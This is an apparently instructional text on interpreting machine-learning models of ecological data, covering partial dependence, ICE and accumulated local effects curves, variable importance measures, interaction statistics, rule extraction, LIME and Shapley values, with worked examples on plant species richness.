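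Partial dependence is the model's average prediction if every site had the same value of one driver and kept its other conditions. This average can mislead when drivers interact. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the response fell by 5 for each unit increase in X₂ when a third variable was negative, and rose by 5 when it was positive. A boosted tree model learned this pattern, but each case applied to about half the data, so the opposite effects nearly cancelled in the average. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was therefore almost flat, which on its own would suggest that X₂ had no effect.

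### One curve per site

Goldstein and colleagues proposed drawing the curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one site changes as a single driver varies and the site's other inputs stay fixed:

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ)

The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves. In the simulation with the flat average, about half the individual curves rose and half fell, forming a clear cross. In the richness example, the curve for site i is x₁ multiplied by that site's rainfall. The curves form a fan, from a flat line at the driest site to a line reaching 1 at the wettest. If the drivers did not interact, the curves would be parallel.

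When the curves start at very different heights, differences in shape are hard to see. A centred ICE plot subtracts each curve's value at a reference point, usually the driver's minimum, so all the curves start from zero. Plotting the slope of each curve instead shows where along the driver's range the interaction occurs. Colouring the curves by a second driver can show which driver is responsible for the interaction.

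Goldstein and colleagues used these plots on a neural network that predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 white wines from their chemistry. On average, the predicted score rose steadily with pH, but for many wines low in alcohol it first fell and then rose. None of these wines had a pH in the range where their curves rose, so the network was extrapolating there, probably from the pattern among wines with more alcohol.

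They spotted this by marking each curve at the wine's actual pH, the only point where all the inputs come from a real observation. Long stretches without marks show where the model had no data of that kind. In the richness example, each curve has a single mark, where temperature equals that site's rainfall, and together the marks follow x₁². The rest of each curve shows predictions for climates that do not occur.

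Crossing curves show that the model contains an interaction, but the model may have learned it from noise. Goldstein and colleagues suggest a visual test for this. The analyst fits a model without the interaction and creates 19 artificial data sets by adding reshuffled errors to its predictions. She then trains the original type of model on each data set, draws the resulting ICE plots, and hides the real plot among them. If an observer can pick out the real one, the interaction is significant at the 5% level. For the wine network, the result was unconvincing because the real plot resembled some of the artificial ones.

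### Predictions for conditions that never occur

Partial dependence and ICE curves both set a driver to each value in turn at every site, leaving the site's other conditions unchanged. For example, a model of plant richness in a mountain range might include temperature and days of snow cover. To compute partial dependence at 20 °C, the analyst sets the temperature to 20 °C at every site, including alpine sites that keep their 200 days of snow. The average then gives the prediction for a hot site with 200 days of snow the same weight as the prediction for a real valley.

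In the richness example, a second model could be x₁x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)². Its extra term is zero whenever temperature equals rainfall, so both models fit the data equally well. At a temperature of 0.8 and no rain, however, the original predicts a richness of 0 and the second predicts 0.64. Partial dependence at 0.8 is 0.40 for the original and 0.57 for the second, and the data cannot show which is right.

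The size of the error depends on how a model behaves away from its training data. A tree ensemble cannot predict values outside the range it learned. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives this as the reason a tree ensemble's partial dependence curves stay close to the right scale when inputs are strongly correlated, but does not test the explanation directly. A neural network without a sigmoid on its output unit does not have this limit.

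Predictions on the right scale can still be wrong. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) simulated 200 observations in which two inputs were almost equal and the response was x₁ + x₂². A single large decision tree fitted these data, but its partial dependence curve was far too high at low values of x₁. The tree had no observations with a low x₁ and a high x₂, so its splits assigned those combinations values learned from other parts of the data.

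A scatterplot of two drivers also often shows which combinations are missing from the data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* proposes another check. The analyst adds up the model's response curves to form a simple predictor, then uses least squares to test whether rescaling each curve by a fitted coefficient improves it. If the inputs are independent, leaving every coefficient at 1 is already best, so an improvement suggests that the inputs are dependent. In the paper's experiments, the improvement grew with the correlation between inputs.

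### Accumulated local effects

One way to avoid impossible climates is to average the predictions only over sites with a temperature close to 0.8. In the richness example, those sites all have a rainfall of 0.8 too, so this conditional average is 0.64, and the whole curve is x₁². The curve shows how predicted richness changes from cold sites to warm ones, but it attributes the effect of rainfall to temperature. Apley compares this to the bias in a regression that leaves out a correlated variable. He calls such a curve a marginal plot, but some software uses that term for partial dependence.

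Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects, starts from small changes in the prediction at real sites:

1. Divide the driver's range into intervals, usually with the same number of sites in each.
2. For every site in an interval, compute the prediction with the driver at the interval's upper edge and again at its lower edge, leaving the other inputs unchanged. Take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
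4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains x.

With edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on, and nₖ sites in interval k, the uncentred curve is

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ) ]

where the outer sum runs up to the interval containing x and the inner sum covers only the sites in interval k. Software then shifts the curve so that its average over all sites is zero.

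Ten intervals of width 0.1 are enough for the richness example. Sites with temperatures between 0.7 and 0.8 have an average rainfall of 0.75, so raising their temperature by 0.1 adds 0.075 to the prediction. In the lowest interval, the average rainfall is 0.05 and the same increase adds 0.005. The first eight steps, from 0.005 to 0.075, add up to 0.32, which is the value of the uncentred curve at 0.8. In general, its value at temperature x₁ is x₁²/2. Centring lowers the value at 0.8 to about 0.15, so the height of a published curve is not a predicted richness.

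Taking differences at the same site removes whatever the other drivers contribute separately. For the response x₁ + x₂², the term x₂² is the same in both predictions and cancels, leaving only the effect of x₁. Apley tested this with neural networks trained on 50 simulated data sets of that form, in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the response included some noise. The networks were about as accurate as the noise allowed. Their accumulated local effects came close to the true curves every time, whereas partial dependence was often too inaccurate to be useful.

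Accumulated local effects are also faster to compute. They require two predictions per site, regardless of the number of intervals, while partial dependence requires one per site for every point on the curve. With 50 points, partial dependence therefore requires 25 times as many predictions. Accumulated local effects also work for tree ensembles, because they use differences across whole intervals rather than exact slopes.

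Narrow intervals may contain too few sites for a stable average. Widening them brings in more sites but moves sites further from their real conditions.

When drivers interact, the accumulated curve is also harder to interpret, because it does not describe how any single site would change over time. In the richness example, the steps at low temperatures come from dry sites and the steps at high temperatures come from wet ones. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.8, the curve rises by 0.315. But if a site with a rainfall of 0.1 warmed by the same amount and its rainfall stayed the same, its predicted richness would rise by only 0.07.

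Apley analysed the same product, x₁x₂, for two normally distributed inputs with mean zero and correlation ρ. Each input's partial dependence is then zero, and its accumulated local effect is ρ(x² − 1). Apley considers it debatable which curve is more meaningful, and advises against interpreting either without also looking at the interaction.

The analyst can extend the method to a surface for two drivers. In each cell of a grid of temperature and rainfall, she computes how much a step in temperature changes the prediction at the upper edge of the rainfall interval, then subtracts the change at the lower edge. The result is zero if the drivers act separately. She then accumulates these differences over the grid and removes each driver's separate effect to get a map of the interaction. Cells without sites remain a problem, and in the richness example most of the grid would be empty.

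### Which question each curve answers

At a temperature of 0.8, the same model has produced values of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.64. All are correct, but they answer different questions:

- **Partial dependence (0.40):** If every site had a temperature of 0.8 and kept its own rainfall, what would the model predict on average?
- **Accumulated local effects (0.32):** Going from the coldest sites to those at 0.8, how much of the change in predicted richness comes from temperature rather than rainfall?
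- **Conditional average (0.64):** What does the model predict for the sites that actually have a temperature of 0.8?

The accumulated local effect for rainfall is also 0.32 at 0.8, so the two drivers together account for the full 0.64. The conditional average is the right curve for describing richness along a natural temperature gradient. Separating the effect of temperature from that of a correlated driver requires one of the other curves.

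The answers also depend on what the model learned about conditions outside the data. All four models in this table predict exactly the same richness at every site:

| Model | Partial dependence at 0.8 | Accumulated local effects at 0.8 | Conditional average at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| x₁x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)² | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| x₁² | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| x₂² | 0.33 | 0 | 0.64 |

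Accumulated local effects are the same for the first two models, whose predictions differ only for climates far from any real site. The effects differ for the last two models because the whole pattern in each model depends on a single driver, and perfectly collinear data cannot show which driver is responsible. Apley's simulations avoided this problem because the inputs were strongly but not perfectly correlated.

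Researchers do not agree on which curve to prefer. Shi and colleagues present accumulated local effects as a way to avoid the limitations of partial dependence, while Yu and colleagues found partial dependence more accurate in their simulations. When drivers are strongly correlated, it makes sense to draw both curves. If they differ greatly, the interpretation depends on interactions, extrapolation, or both.

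### Uncertainty

Papers often show response curves as single lines. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) warns that such a line hides uncertainty from two sources. The line is an average over a limited sample of sites, and different training data would have produced a different model.

A band computed from one fitted model includes only the uncertainty in the average. In the richness example, suppose there are 400 sites and the model is x₁x₂. At a temperature of 0.8, the predictions averaged for the partial dependence have a standard deviation of 0.23. Dividing by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of about 0.012 and a 95% band from 0.38 to 0.42. If training had produced x₁² instead, all 400 predictions would be 0.64 and the band would have no width. Both models fit the data perfectly, but at this temperature neither band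 includes the other model's curve.

Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, set out to connect these curves to the process that generated the data. If the aim is to learn about that process rather than about one particular model, the band has to include the variation between models. Bootstrapping is a common way to estimate it:

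1. Draw as many sites as there are in the data set, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Train a new model on this sample, using new random starting weights if it is a neural network.
3. Compute its response curve at the same driver values as before.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. At each driver value, the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves forms the band.

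Retraining on the original data with different starting weights is quicker, but shows only how much the result depends on the training procedure. If neighbouring plots resemble each other, it is better to resample groups of plots, because single plots are not independent.

Another approach is to draw a band around the average of k refitted curves. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes intervals of this kind based on the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom:

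average curve ± t · √(estimated variance of the average)

If each model had its own independent data, this variance would be the variance between the curves divided by k. But resampled training sets share many sites, so the calculation needs a correction. Without one, an analyst could make the band as narrow as she liked just by refitting the model more often.

Variation between models can be the larger part of the uncertainty. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example in which students' mathematics grades are predicted from information including their Portuguese grades. It compares an uncertainty band for one fitted model with a band that also includes model error, and finds that model error accounts for most of the uncertainty. The second band is especially wide for Portuguese grades below 8 and above 17, where more data would help most.

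Some models estimate their own uncertainty. A Gaussian process, for example, gives each prediction a variance that grows with distance from the training data. *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (2021) uses this variance to draw a band around the partial dependence curve, which is wider where training data are sparse. This method needs only one fitted model, but the band is reliable only if the model's uncertainty estimates are.

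Refitting cannot correct an error that all the models share. If every random forest in a bootstrap divides the effect of temperature evenly between temperature and rainfall, their curves will agree closely, so the band will be narrow even if rainfall has no effect on richness.

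## Ranking drivers and finding interactions in tree ensembles

An ecologist with twenty candidate drivers often wants to rank them before drawing any curves. Variable importance scores provide a ranking by measuring how much the model relies on each input. Different ways of calculating these scores can give different results for the same model. Yu and colleagues compared four methods that are common in ecology: Gini importance, split importance, permutation importance and conditional permutation importance.

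Eight imaginary plots are enough to compute all four. Four plots are warm and four are cool, and in each group two have fertile soil and two have poor. Cool plots with poor soil each have 10 plant species. Warmth adds 6 species and fertile soil adds 4, so the counts are 10, 10, 14, 14, 16, 16, 20 and 20, with a variance of 13.

### Scores based on splits

A regression tree chooses each split to make the plots within the resulting groups as similar as possible. Gini importance credits each driver with the improvement from its own splits. If a split divides a group of n plots into a left and a right group, the improvement is

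(n/N) · [ V − (n_L/n) · V_L − (n_R/n) · V_R ]

where N is the number of plots in the whole tree and V, V_L and V_R are the variances of the response in the three groups. The score is the sum over all the driver's splits, averaged over the trees. For categories such as presence and absence, the Gini index, a measure of how mixed a group is, replaces the variance.

The tree first splits the eight plots by temperature. This reduces the variance from 13 to 4 in each half, so temperature scores 9. It then splits each half by soil, which removes the remaining variance, so soil scores 4.

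Split importance, a common measure in software for boosted regression trees, counts how many times the trees split on a driver. In this tree, soil has two splits and temperature has one, so soil ranks first even though it explains less than half as much of the variance as temperature. Some packages instead weight each split by how much it improves the model.

Both scores favour drivers with many distinct values, because a tree can split these in more ways and one of the splits may fit the noise quite well by chance. A tree can split 300 plots in only one way by whether they have burned, in 299 ways by elevation if every plot's elevation is different, and in 524,287 ways by vegetation type if there are 20 types.

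Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) demonstrated the problem in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, using 120 simulated observations and five inputs unrelated to the response. One input was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs, ordinary random forests split more often on inputs with more categories, and the bias in Gini importance was even stronger. Permutation importance averaged close to zero for all five inputs, as it should, but it varied most for the input with 20 categories, so that input could still rank near the top in a single study.

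Their solution is a forest of conditional inference trees, which use statistical tests to choose the splitting variable. Each tree must train on a random subset of the data drawn without replacement, because the usual resampling with replacement brings some of the bias back. Ecologists who want to keep an ordinary forest can use the corrected Gini score from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018), which takes barely more time to compute than the original.

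### Shuffling one driver

Permutation importance measures how much worse the predictions become when one driver's values are in the wrong places. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, give a procedure that works for any model:

1. Compute the model's error, preferably on data it was not trained on.
2. Shuffle the values of one driver among the sites.
3. Predict the response again without retraining, and compute the new error.
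4. Subtract the original error from the new one, or divide the new error by the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other drivers.

Using differences, the importance of driver j is

PIⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with driver j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where L is the error for one site, such as the squared difference between observed and predicted richness. A random forest has test data built in, because each tree's resample leaves out about a third of the sites. The original version of the method shuffles the driver among those sites for one tree at a time, then averages the results over all the trees.

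Shuffling temperature among the eight plots gives half of them the wrong temperature, on average. Each of those predictions is then wrong by 6 species, so the mean squared error rises by 36/2 = 18. With soil, each is wrong by 4 species, so the error rises by 16/2 = 8.

This method also works for neural networks because it needs only predictions, whereas Gini and split importance require splits, which neural networks don't have. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007) introduced a version for neural networks in ecology in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*. It ranked inputs at least as well as connection weights did on simulated data.

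### What happens when drivers are correlated

Suppose the eight plots also have rainfall records, and every warm plot is wet and every cool plot is dry. A random forest can use either driver. If half the trees split on temperature and half on rainfall, the predictions stay the same but the importance scores change.

Two other measures take such overlap into account. Conditional permutation shuffles temperature only among plots with similar values of the correlated drivers, so a wet plot receives the temperature of another wet plot. The other measure drops the driver, trains a new model f₋ⱼ without it, and records the increase in error:

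Dⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

The scores for the eight plots are:

| Measure | Temperature, if rainfall is not an input | Temperature | Rainfall | Soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini importance | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Permutation, tree by tree | 18 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Permutation, whole forest | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Conditional permutation | 18 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dropping and refitting | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

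Adding rainfall halves temperature's Gini importance. If snow cover could also stand in for temperature, each of the three would score 3 and rank below soil. Permutation importance depends on whether the analyst shuffles temperature separately for each tree or once for the whole forest. When it is shuffled for the whole forest, a wrong temperature affects only half the trees, so the average prediction is off by 3 rather than 6, and the score, which uses the squared error, falls to a quarter. Temperature then ranks below soil, although its effect on richness is larger.

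Conditional permutation gives temperature a score of 0 because all the wet plots are warm, so shuffling temperature among them changes nothing. Dropping temperature doesn't reduce accuracy either, because the model can use rainfall instead. An ecologist who removed both drivers because of these zeros would lose most of the model's accuracy.

Correlation between inputs can also inflate permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch (2019) showed this in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* with ten simulated inputs, five of which (x₁ to x₅) had a true coefficient of 1. When all the inputs were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked these two above x₃ to x₅, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked the inputs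 correctly.

Hooker and Mentch attribute the incorrect rankings to extrapolation to impossible combinations of driver values, a problem that also affects partial dependence. When shuffling turns a cold, dry site into a hot, dry one, some trees predict its richness from hot, wet sites and others from cold, dry ones. The prediction can therefore change a lot even if the driver has no effect on the response. More data helped in their simulations, but even 5,000 observations did not fully correct the ranking when drivers were strongly correlated.

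### What the repairs cost

Conditional permutation needs a definition of "similar" sites. In *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008) derive this definition from the forest. For each tree, they collect the thresholds that split the drivers correlated with the one being tested, use them to divide the data into a grid, and shuffle the tested driver only within each cell. A neural network has no such thresholds, so the analyst has to define the groups separately or model each driver's distribution given the others.

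In one simulation, four of twelve inputs had correlations of 0.9 with one another. Ordinary permutation greatly overstated the importance of the correlated inputs. With conditional permutation, two correlated inputs with coefficients of 5 received almost the same importance scores as two independent inputs with coefficients of −5.

However, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional permutation can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated inputs, because it estimates the same quantity as dropping the variable and refitting. This is compatible with the close match between scores and coefficients in the 2008 simulation if the simulation's grid cells were coarse. With exact conditioning and a perfectly fitted model, the correlated inputs would have scored only about 13% as much as the independent ones, so the match probably depended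 on incomplete conditioning.

The grid also causes practical problems. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, found that the original software was slow and gave unstable scores. It missed U-shaped relationships between continuous drivers, and in large data sets it conditioned on drivers that were only slightly correlated. Their new version chooses the conditioning variables separately for each tree and ran more than ten times faster on a test data set.

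Dropping a driver and refitting the model avoids impossible combinations, but requires another model for every driver. With neural networks, the analyst should also train each version several times, because random starting weights alone can change the error.

Debeer and Strobl argue that the right measure depends on the question. An agency that can record only one variable needs to know how well each predicts richness by itself. On the eight plots, temperature alone explains 9 of the 13 units of variance, and so does rainfall alone. If the agency already has rainfall records, adding temperature explains no more of the variance. A ranking based on Shapley values averages each driver's contribution over such cases, which gives each driver 4.5. We can't tell from any of these numbers which of the two affects the plants.

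Computing both ordinary and conditional permutation importance is a simple check. In simulations for *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for scores inflated by extrapolation, the two scores were similar for independent inputs, but correlated inputs had much higher ordinary than conditional scores. A large gap is a reason to report correlated drivers as a group. The analyst can shuffle temperature and rainfall together, keeping each pair of values intact. On the eight plots, this gives the pair a score of 18.

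### Measuring interactions

A tree can split on one driver and then another without containing an interaction. In the eight-plot tree, the soil splits come after the temperature split, but fertile soil adds 4 species on both warm and cool plots.

The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) proposed in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measures interactions in the predictions themselves. It compares the partial dependence on two drivers together, F_jk, with the sum of their separate partial dependences, F_j and F_k:

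H²_jk = Σᵢ [ F_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − F_j(xᵢⱼ) − F_k(xᵢₖ) ]² / Σᵢ F_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

Each function is first shifted to have a mean of zero, and the sums then run over all sites. H² is the share of the variation in the joint effect that the separate effects do not explain, so it is 0 when the drivers do not interact.

Suppose a model predicts 18 species on warm, wet plots and 10 on all others, and the four combinations of temperature and rainfall are equally common. The mean prediction is 12. Partial dependence is 10 for cool and 14 for warm, or −2 and 2 after subtracting the mean. It is also 10 for dry and 14 for wet.

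| Plot | Joint effect | Sum of separate effects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, dry | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Cool, wet | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Warm, dry | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Warm, wet | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 16 and the squared joint effects to 48, so H² is 1/3. Some software reports the square root, H, which is 0.58 here.

Twenty drivers form 190 pairs. To avoid testing them all, Friedman and Popescu first calculate whether each driver interacts with anything:

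H²_j = Σᵢ [ F(xᵢ) − F_j(xᵢⱼ) − F₋ⱼ(xᵢ,₋ⱼ) ]² / Σᵢ F(xᵢ)²

Here F is the full prediction and F₋ⱼ is the partial dependence on all the other drivers together. Only drivers with a high value need testing in pairs. The statistic also works for neural networks, but it can be slow to compute because, with 1,000 sites, each partial dependence function can require a million predictions.

A pair of drivers can have a high H² even when their interaction matters little to richness, because the denominator includes only the joint effect of those two drivers. If both have tiny effects, their interaction can make up most of that joint effect and still be negligible. Dividing by the variation in the full predictions instead measures the interaction's importance in the whole model.

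Noise also raises H² above zero. To find out how large H² can get by chance, the analyst can recalculate it for models trained on artificial data sets without interactions, much as in the visual test for ICE plots. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes this approach for rule-based models.

Collinearity is harder to deal with. In the earlier region where rainfall always equals temperature, the models x₁x₂ and x₁² give identical predictions at every site, but H² is 0.06 for the first and 0 for the second. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a very accurate model can contain substantial interactions that do not exist in nature if its inputs are strongly collinear.

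### Displaying interactions with a surrogate model

The H-statistic measures how strong an interaction is but does not show its form. For that, an ecologist can fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the ensemble. It could be a small decision tree, an additive model or a smooth surface. The steps are:

1. Use the trained ensemble to predict the response at every site.
2. Fit the simpler model to these predictions instead of the observed values.
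3. Measure how closely it reproduces the ensemble's predictions at sites that neither model has seen.
4. If the match is good, interpret the simpler model.

Yu and colleagues plotted a random forest's predictions of simulated species richness against two drivers at a time, using loess, which builds a smooth surface from many local regressions. With 5,500 samples, the surface for temperature and rainfall showed richness peaking at intermediate temperatures, as expected, and levelling off as rainfall increased. With 1,000 samples, fire frequency appeared to raise richness in cold places, where the larger sample had shown almost no effect.

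Such a surface leaves out the other drivers, so some of fire's effect can show up as an effect of temperature, as it can in a conditional average. Holding the other drivers fixed would avoid this, but could bring back the impossible combinations.

Faithfulness to the ensemble can be expressed as an R² with the ensemble's predictions ŷᵢ in place of observations:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − m)²

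where gᵢ is the surrogate's prediction and m is the mean of the ŷᵢ. For the four types of plot above, the best surrogate without an interaction predicts 8, 12, 12 and 16 species. Its R² is 2/3, but it misses the interaction completely. If warm, wet plots were rare, the overall R² could be a poor guide to how well the surrogate describes them. It is therefore worth mapping the differences between the two models and calculating R² separately for the conditions of interest.

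A surrogate with an R² of 0.95 might faithfully describe a forest that predicts richness badly, so the ensemble's own accuracy needs a separate test against observations.

### Extracting a short list of rules

Another way to simplify an ensemble is to keep only a few of its rules. Each path from the top of a tree to a final group is a rule, such as "if the plot is warmer than 12 °C and gets more than 800 mm of rain, add 3 species." An ensemble of 500 trees, each six splits deep, contains 32,000 rules.

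Friedman and Popescu's RuleFit method fits the weights of all the rules together, along with linear terms for the original drivers. A penalty on the size of the weights typically sets 80 to 90% of them to zero. But the remaining rules can still be long, and they can suggest interactions that the model does not contain. If one rule adds 3 species on warm, wet plots and another adds 3 on warm, dry plots, together they add 3 on every warm plot, wet or dry.

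Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, shorten the rules as well as reducing their number. Their method treats every node in every tree as a possible end point, including those partway down, so it can keep the first two conditions of a rule and discard the rest. It chooses nodes k and weights wₖ to minimise

½ · Σᵢ ( yᵢ − Σₖ wₖ mₖ(xᵢ) )² + (1/2γ) · Σₖ wₖ²

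where yᵢ is the response after subtracting its mean, and mₖ(xᵢ) is the average of these centred responses in node k if site i belongs to that node, and 0 otherwise. The second term discourages large weights, and γ controls how strongly. The solution must satisfy three conditions:

- Only selected nodes can have a weight other than zero.
- If the method selects a node, it cannot also select any node below it in the same tree.
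- The total cost of the selected nodes cannot exceed a budget K.

If every node counts as 1 towards the limit K, K is the maximum number of rules. If each node counts as its depth, K limits the total number of conditions, which favours short rules. A third option is to count the number of different drivers in each rule.

Liu and colleagues' exact algorithm repeatedly tightens a lower bound on the error until a solution reaches it. For an ensemble of 100 trees, each three splits deep, it found the best 20 rules in under two seconds, while a commercial solver had not finished after three hours. A faster approximate algorithm updates one tree at a time and produces rule sets of many sizes, so the analyst can see where extra rules stop improving accuracy. In an example with wind data, that happened at about 16 rules.

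They tested the approximate algorithm on 25 data sets, using boosted ensembles and keeping between 10 and 25 rules. Compared with FIRE, the best earlier rule-extraction method in the test, R² on new data was about 8% higher for trees three splits deep, 20% higher for five and 50% higher for seven. With only 10 rules, R² was typically about 10% lower than for the full ensemble. Two examples give a sense of the scale:

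| Prediction | Single tree | 10 extracted rules | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The intensive-care rules fit on a scorecard that starts from the average stay and adds or subtracts days for each rule that applies. For example, it subtracts 0.85 days for patients with seven or fewer distinct diagnoses. An ecologist could present predicted richness in the same way.

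These tests measured accuracy, not whether the rules describe real relationships. When drivers are collinear, small changes in the data can determine which driver's rule is selected. Repeating the whole procedure on resampled plots shows which rules appear each time.

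## Explaining predictions at single sites with Shapley values and local models

Rankings, response curves and rules describe how a model behaves over a whole region, but many decisions concern one place. If a model predicts that a reserve has low suitability for elephants, its manager wants to know which conditions there lowered the prediction. An average response curve may mislead her because it can hide opposite effects in wet and dry places.

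The most important driver across a continent can be irrelevant within one district, because it hardly varies there. In *Explainable artificial intelligence enhances the ecological interpretability*, Ryo, Angelov and colleagues (2021) point out that conservation and management happen at this smaller scale, where many variables are nearly constant and a simple model is often accurate enough. They suggest explaining distribution models site by site, and demonstrate this with a method called LIME.

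### Fitting a simple model around one site

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. Like the surrogate models described earlier, it imitates a complex model with a simpler one, but only for conditions close to those at one site:

1. Invent many sites with conditions similar to the real one.
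2. Use the trained model to predict the response at each invented site.
3. Give each invented site a weight that falls with its distance from the real one.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a linear regression on a handful of drivers, to the weighted predictions.

The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. Formally, the algorithm chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

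where L measures how badly g reproduces the complex model f near site x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) is a penalty that grows with the number of parameters in g.

The choice of πₓ can change whether a driver appears to matter. Suppose temperature x runs from 0 to 1, predicted richness follows the hump-shaped curve 4x(1 − x), and the site is at x = 0.2. A straight line fitted to neighbours spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3 has a slope of 2.4, so warmth appears to raise richness steeply. If the neighbours cover the whole range with equal weight, the slope is 0 and temperature appears not to matter. The invented sites are also sampled at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as another source of uncertainty.

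Ryo and colleagues trained a random forest on public records of African elephants, 10,000 random background points and standard climate variables. Its AUC on test data was 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rainfall in the wettest quarter of the year had the highest permutation importance, and suitability rose with this rainfall up to a point and then levelled off.

They then applied LIME to three randomly chosen sites and examined the five most influential variables at each. At site A, the random forest predicted a suitability of 1.00, and all five conditions favoured elephants. Predicted suitability was lower at the other two sites. According to LIME, dry-season rainfall lowered the prediction at site B, and temperature lowered it at site C. Rainfall in the wettest quarter was not among the top five variables at any of the three sites.

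This fits the idea that continental and local drivers differ, but the evidence is weak because it covers only three sites and the local models did not match the random forest perfectly. Ryo and colleagues meant the analysis only as a demonstration and did not correct for the similarity of neighbouring records, which may have inflated the AUC. They also don't treat the explanations as causal. They consider LIME useful for detecting when a model relies on a variable that ecologists have good reason to think irrelevant, or on one whose influence changes across the map in an implausible way.

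### Dividing a prediction among the drivers

LIME's local slopes need not add up to the prediction, but Shapley values do. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Lundberg and Lee adapted his solution to machine learning in 2017 as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

The calculation starts from the model's average prediction over a set of reference sites. It then fills in the conditions at the site of interest one driver at a time and records how much each addition changes the prediction. Because the change can depend on which drivers are already in place, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. For driver i out of d drivers, it is

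φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every group of drivers that leaves out i, |S| is the number of drivers in the group, and v(S) is the average prediction when the drivers in S have the site's values and the others are absent. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the drivers in S come before i.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) lists four properties, and only this formula has all four. The shares add up to the site's prediction minus the average prediction. Two drivers that always make the same difference get equal shares, and a driver that never makes a difference gets zero. If v is the sum of two functions, each driver's share is the sum of its shares under those two functions.

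An exact calculation goes through 2^(d−1) groups for each of the d drivers. That is 32,768 groups with 16 drivers and too many to compute with 80, so general-purpose software uses a random sample of groups. For tree ensembles, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees.

### What "absent" means

A trained model needs a value for every input, so the analyst cannot leave rainfall out. Instead, analysts usually fill in the absent drivers with values from other sites and average the predictions. For marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, they draw the substitutes without regard to the known drivers. The conditional version uses only sites that match the known drivers, so a warm site gets the rainfall of other warm sites.

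The difference is easy to see in a model that uses only one of two correlated drivers. Let the prediction be f = 2 · temperature. Temperature and rainfall are both standardised and jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.9, and both equal 1 at the site. The prediction there is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so there are 2 units to share out. With two drivers, the formula for temperature reduces to

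φ_T = ½ [ v(T) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(T, R) − v(R) ]

and the one for rainfall is the same with T and R exchanged. When temperature is known, the prediction is 2 whatever the rainfall. Everything turns on v(R), the average prediction when only rainfall is known.

If the analyst draws temperature independently, its average is 0, so v(R) = 0. Temperature's share is ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2, and rainfall's is 0. If she draws temperature from sites with a rainfall of 1, its average is 0.9, so v(R) = 1.8. Temperature's share is then ½ · 2 + ½ · 0.2 = 1.1, and rainfall's is ½ · 1.8 + ½ · 0 = 0.9. Rainfall gets almost half the credit in the conditional version because it carries information about temperature, even though changing rainfall would never change a prediction.

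Two other models help to show what each version is good for. Both also predict 2 at this site, and their predictions elsewhere are strongly correlated with those of the first:

| Fitted model | Marginal shares (temperature, rainfall) | Conditional shares (temperature, rainfall) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 · temperature | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 |
| temperature + rainfall | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
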